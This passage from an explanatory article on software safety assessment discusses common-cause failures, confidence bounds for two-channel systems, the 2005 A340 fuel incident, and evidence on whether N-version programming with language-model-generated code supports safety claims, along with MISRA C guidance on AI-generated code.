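P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values when there is no common fault. With C at one in 100,000, the earlier example gives about two failures in 100,000 demands. If both P_A and P_B improve to one in 10,000, their product falls to one in 100 million, but C keeps the total close to one in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no figure lower than one in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

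An incident in February 2005 shows what C has to cover. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged "healthiest" sent the commands, but a fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace these problems to one flawed idea of how to judge a computer's health, which was built into the requirements of several components. A monitor that checked each component against its requirements would probably have found nothing wrong, so they recommend monitoring the safety properties of the whole system.

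Littlewood and Povyakalo's alternative doesn't require estimating how the beliefs are linked. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, the doubts add up to 15%. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This holds no matter how the doubts overlap, but it leaves up to a 15% chance that the system is worse, perhaps much worse.

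Adding up the doubts about each claim becomes impractical in a large argument where every claim has to hold, because twenty claims with 5% doubt each would leave no confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes this problem in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety arguments. The paper also finds the method's assumptions too simple for claims that depend on the same team or budget. In its example, the same people may have to monitor incidents and take an AI system offline.

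### Safety engineers on generated code

Almeida and colleagues tested generated programs in the ordinary two-channel arrangement, where a pair fails only if both programs fail on the same input. For one contest task, they compared pools whose programs failed on average once in 100,000 inputs. Pairs of one human-written and one generated program failed 407 times less often than single programs, and pairs of generated programs failed 119 times less often. If the programs in a pair had failed independently, the factor would have been 100,000.

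These are averages over large pools, and many of the programs never failed. The test set for this task had only 5,000 inputs, so any program that failed had a failure rate of at least one in 5,000. The averages provide little evidence about the particular pair a certifier has to judge.

In a June 2026 thread called *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, members of a system safety mailing list discussed whether generated versions suit such uses. Derek Jones (2026) opened the thread with a paper in which a language model produced five implementations of a 23,000-line specification, each in a different programming language. Jones argued that N-version programming had been a great but expensive idea, that language models had made it cheap, and that the problem of correctness had moved from the code to the specification.

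Martyn Thomas (2026) replied that the paper did not claim high dependability. Knight and Leveson's students had been taught in similar ways and made similar mistakes, and Thomas suspected that several language models might also make similar mistakes to one another. Thomas wanted more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications. Steve Tockey (2026) was more sceptical, because models learn from existing code that contains the same common defects. Tockey also thought correctness had always depended on the specification, and that the important question was which form of specification makes correct code most likely.

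Jones answered that using models trained in different cultures, such as Chinese and American ones, and using different programming languages would reduce the overlap. The experiments only partly support this, because mixing models left much of the overlap in place and the effect of mixing languages varied widely between studies. None of this evidence comes close to supporting a safety claim of one in 100,000, so Thomas's caution seems right for now.

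*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes a similar position on systems in which models write, defend and test software. It argues that developers must measure how independent the actual pair of components is and can't infer this from who built them. A different model or a deterministic tool can independently check for the kinds of fault it covers, but a person still has to decide what the specification should require.

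According to Parasoft, which sells compliance tools, MISRA C holds AI-generated code to the same standard as human-written code because language models lack the deterministic guarantees of conventional code generators. MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for writing safety-related software in C, relaxes some requirements for code from conventional generators, which translate a design model in a fixed way. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* reports that the 2025 edition moves this guidance into a separate document. Parasoft's announcement in DEVOPSdigest, *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*, advises against applying the relaxed rules to AI-generated code.

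In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) proposes automating much more. AI tools would write the architecture, code and tests for automotive software and carry out the reviews. Static analysis and code coverage would check their work, with few human interventions. The proposal is mainly theoretical, and in the experiments described earlier, generated tests with high coverage still missed most faults. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models by how autonomous the model is, how much harm an error could do and how easily people can inspect the result. They see substantial benefits, but also significant risk without appropriate safeguards.

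Models can also write the safety argument, but Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that most of the value of a hazard list or safety case lies in what engineers learn while producing it. Nobody can tell from the finished document whether that learning took place. It matters here because the estimates of C and p_B above depend on the judgement of people who understand the system well enough to know what might be missing.
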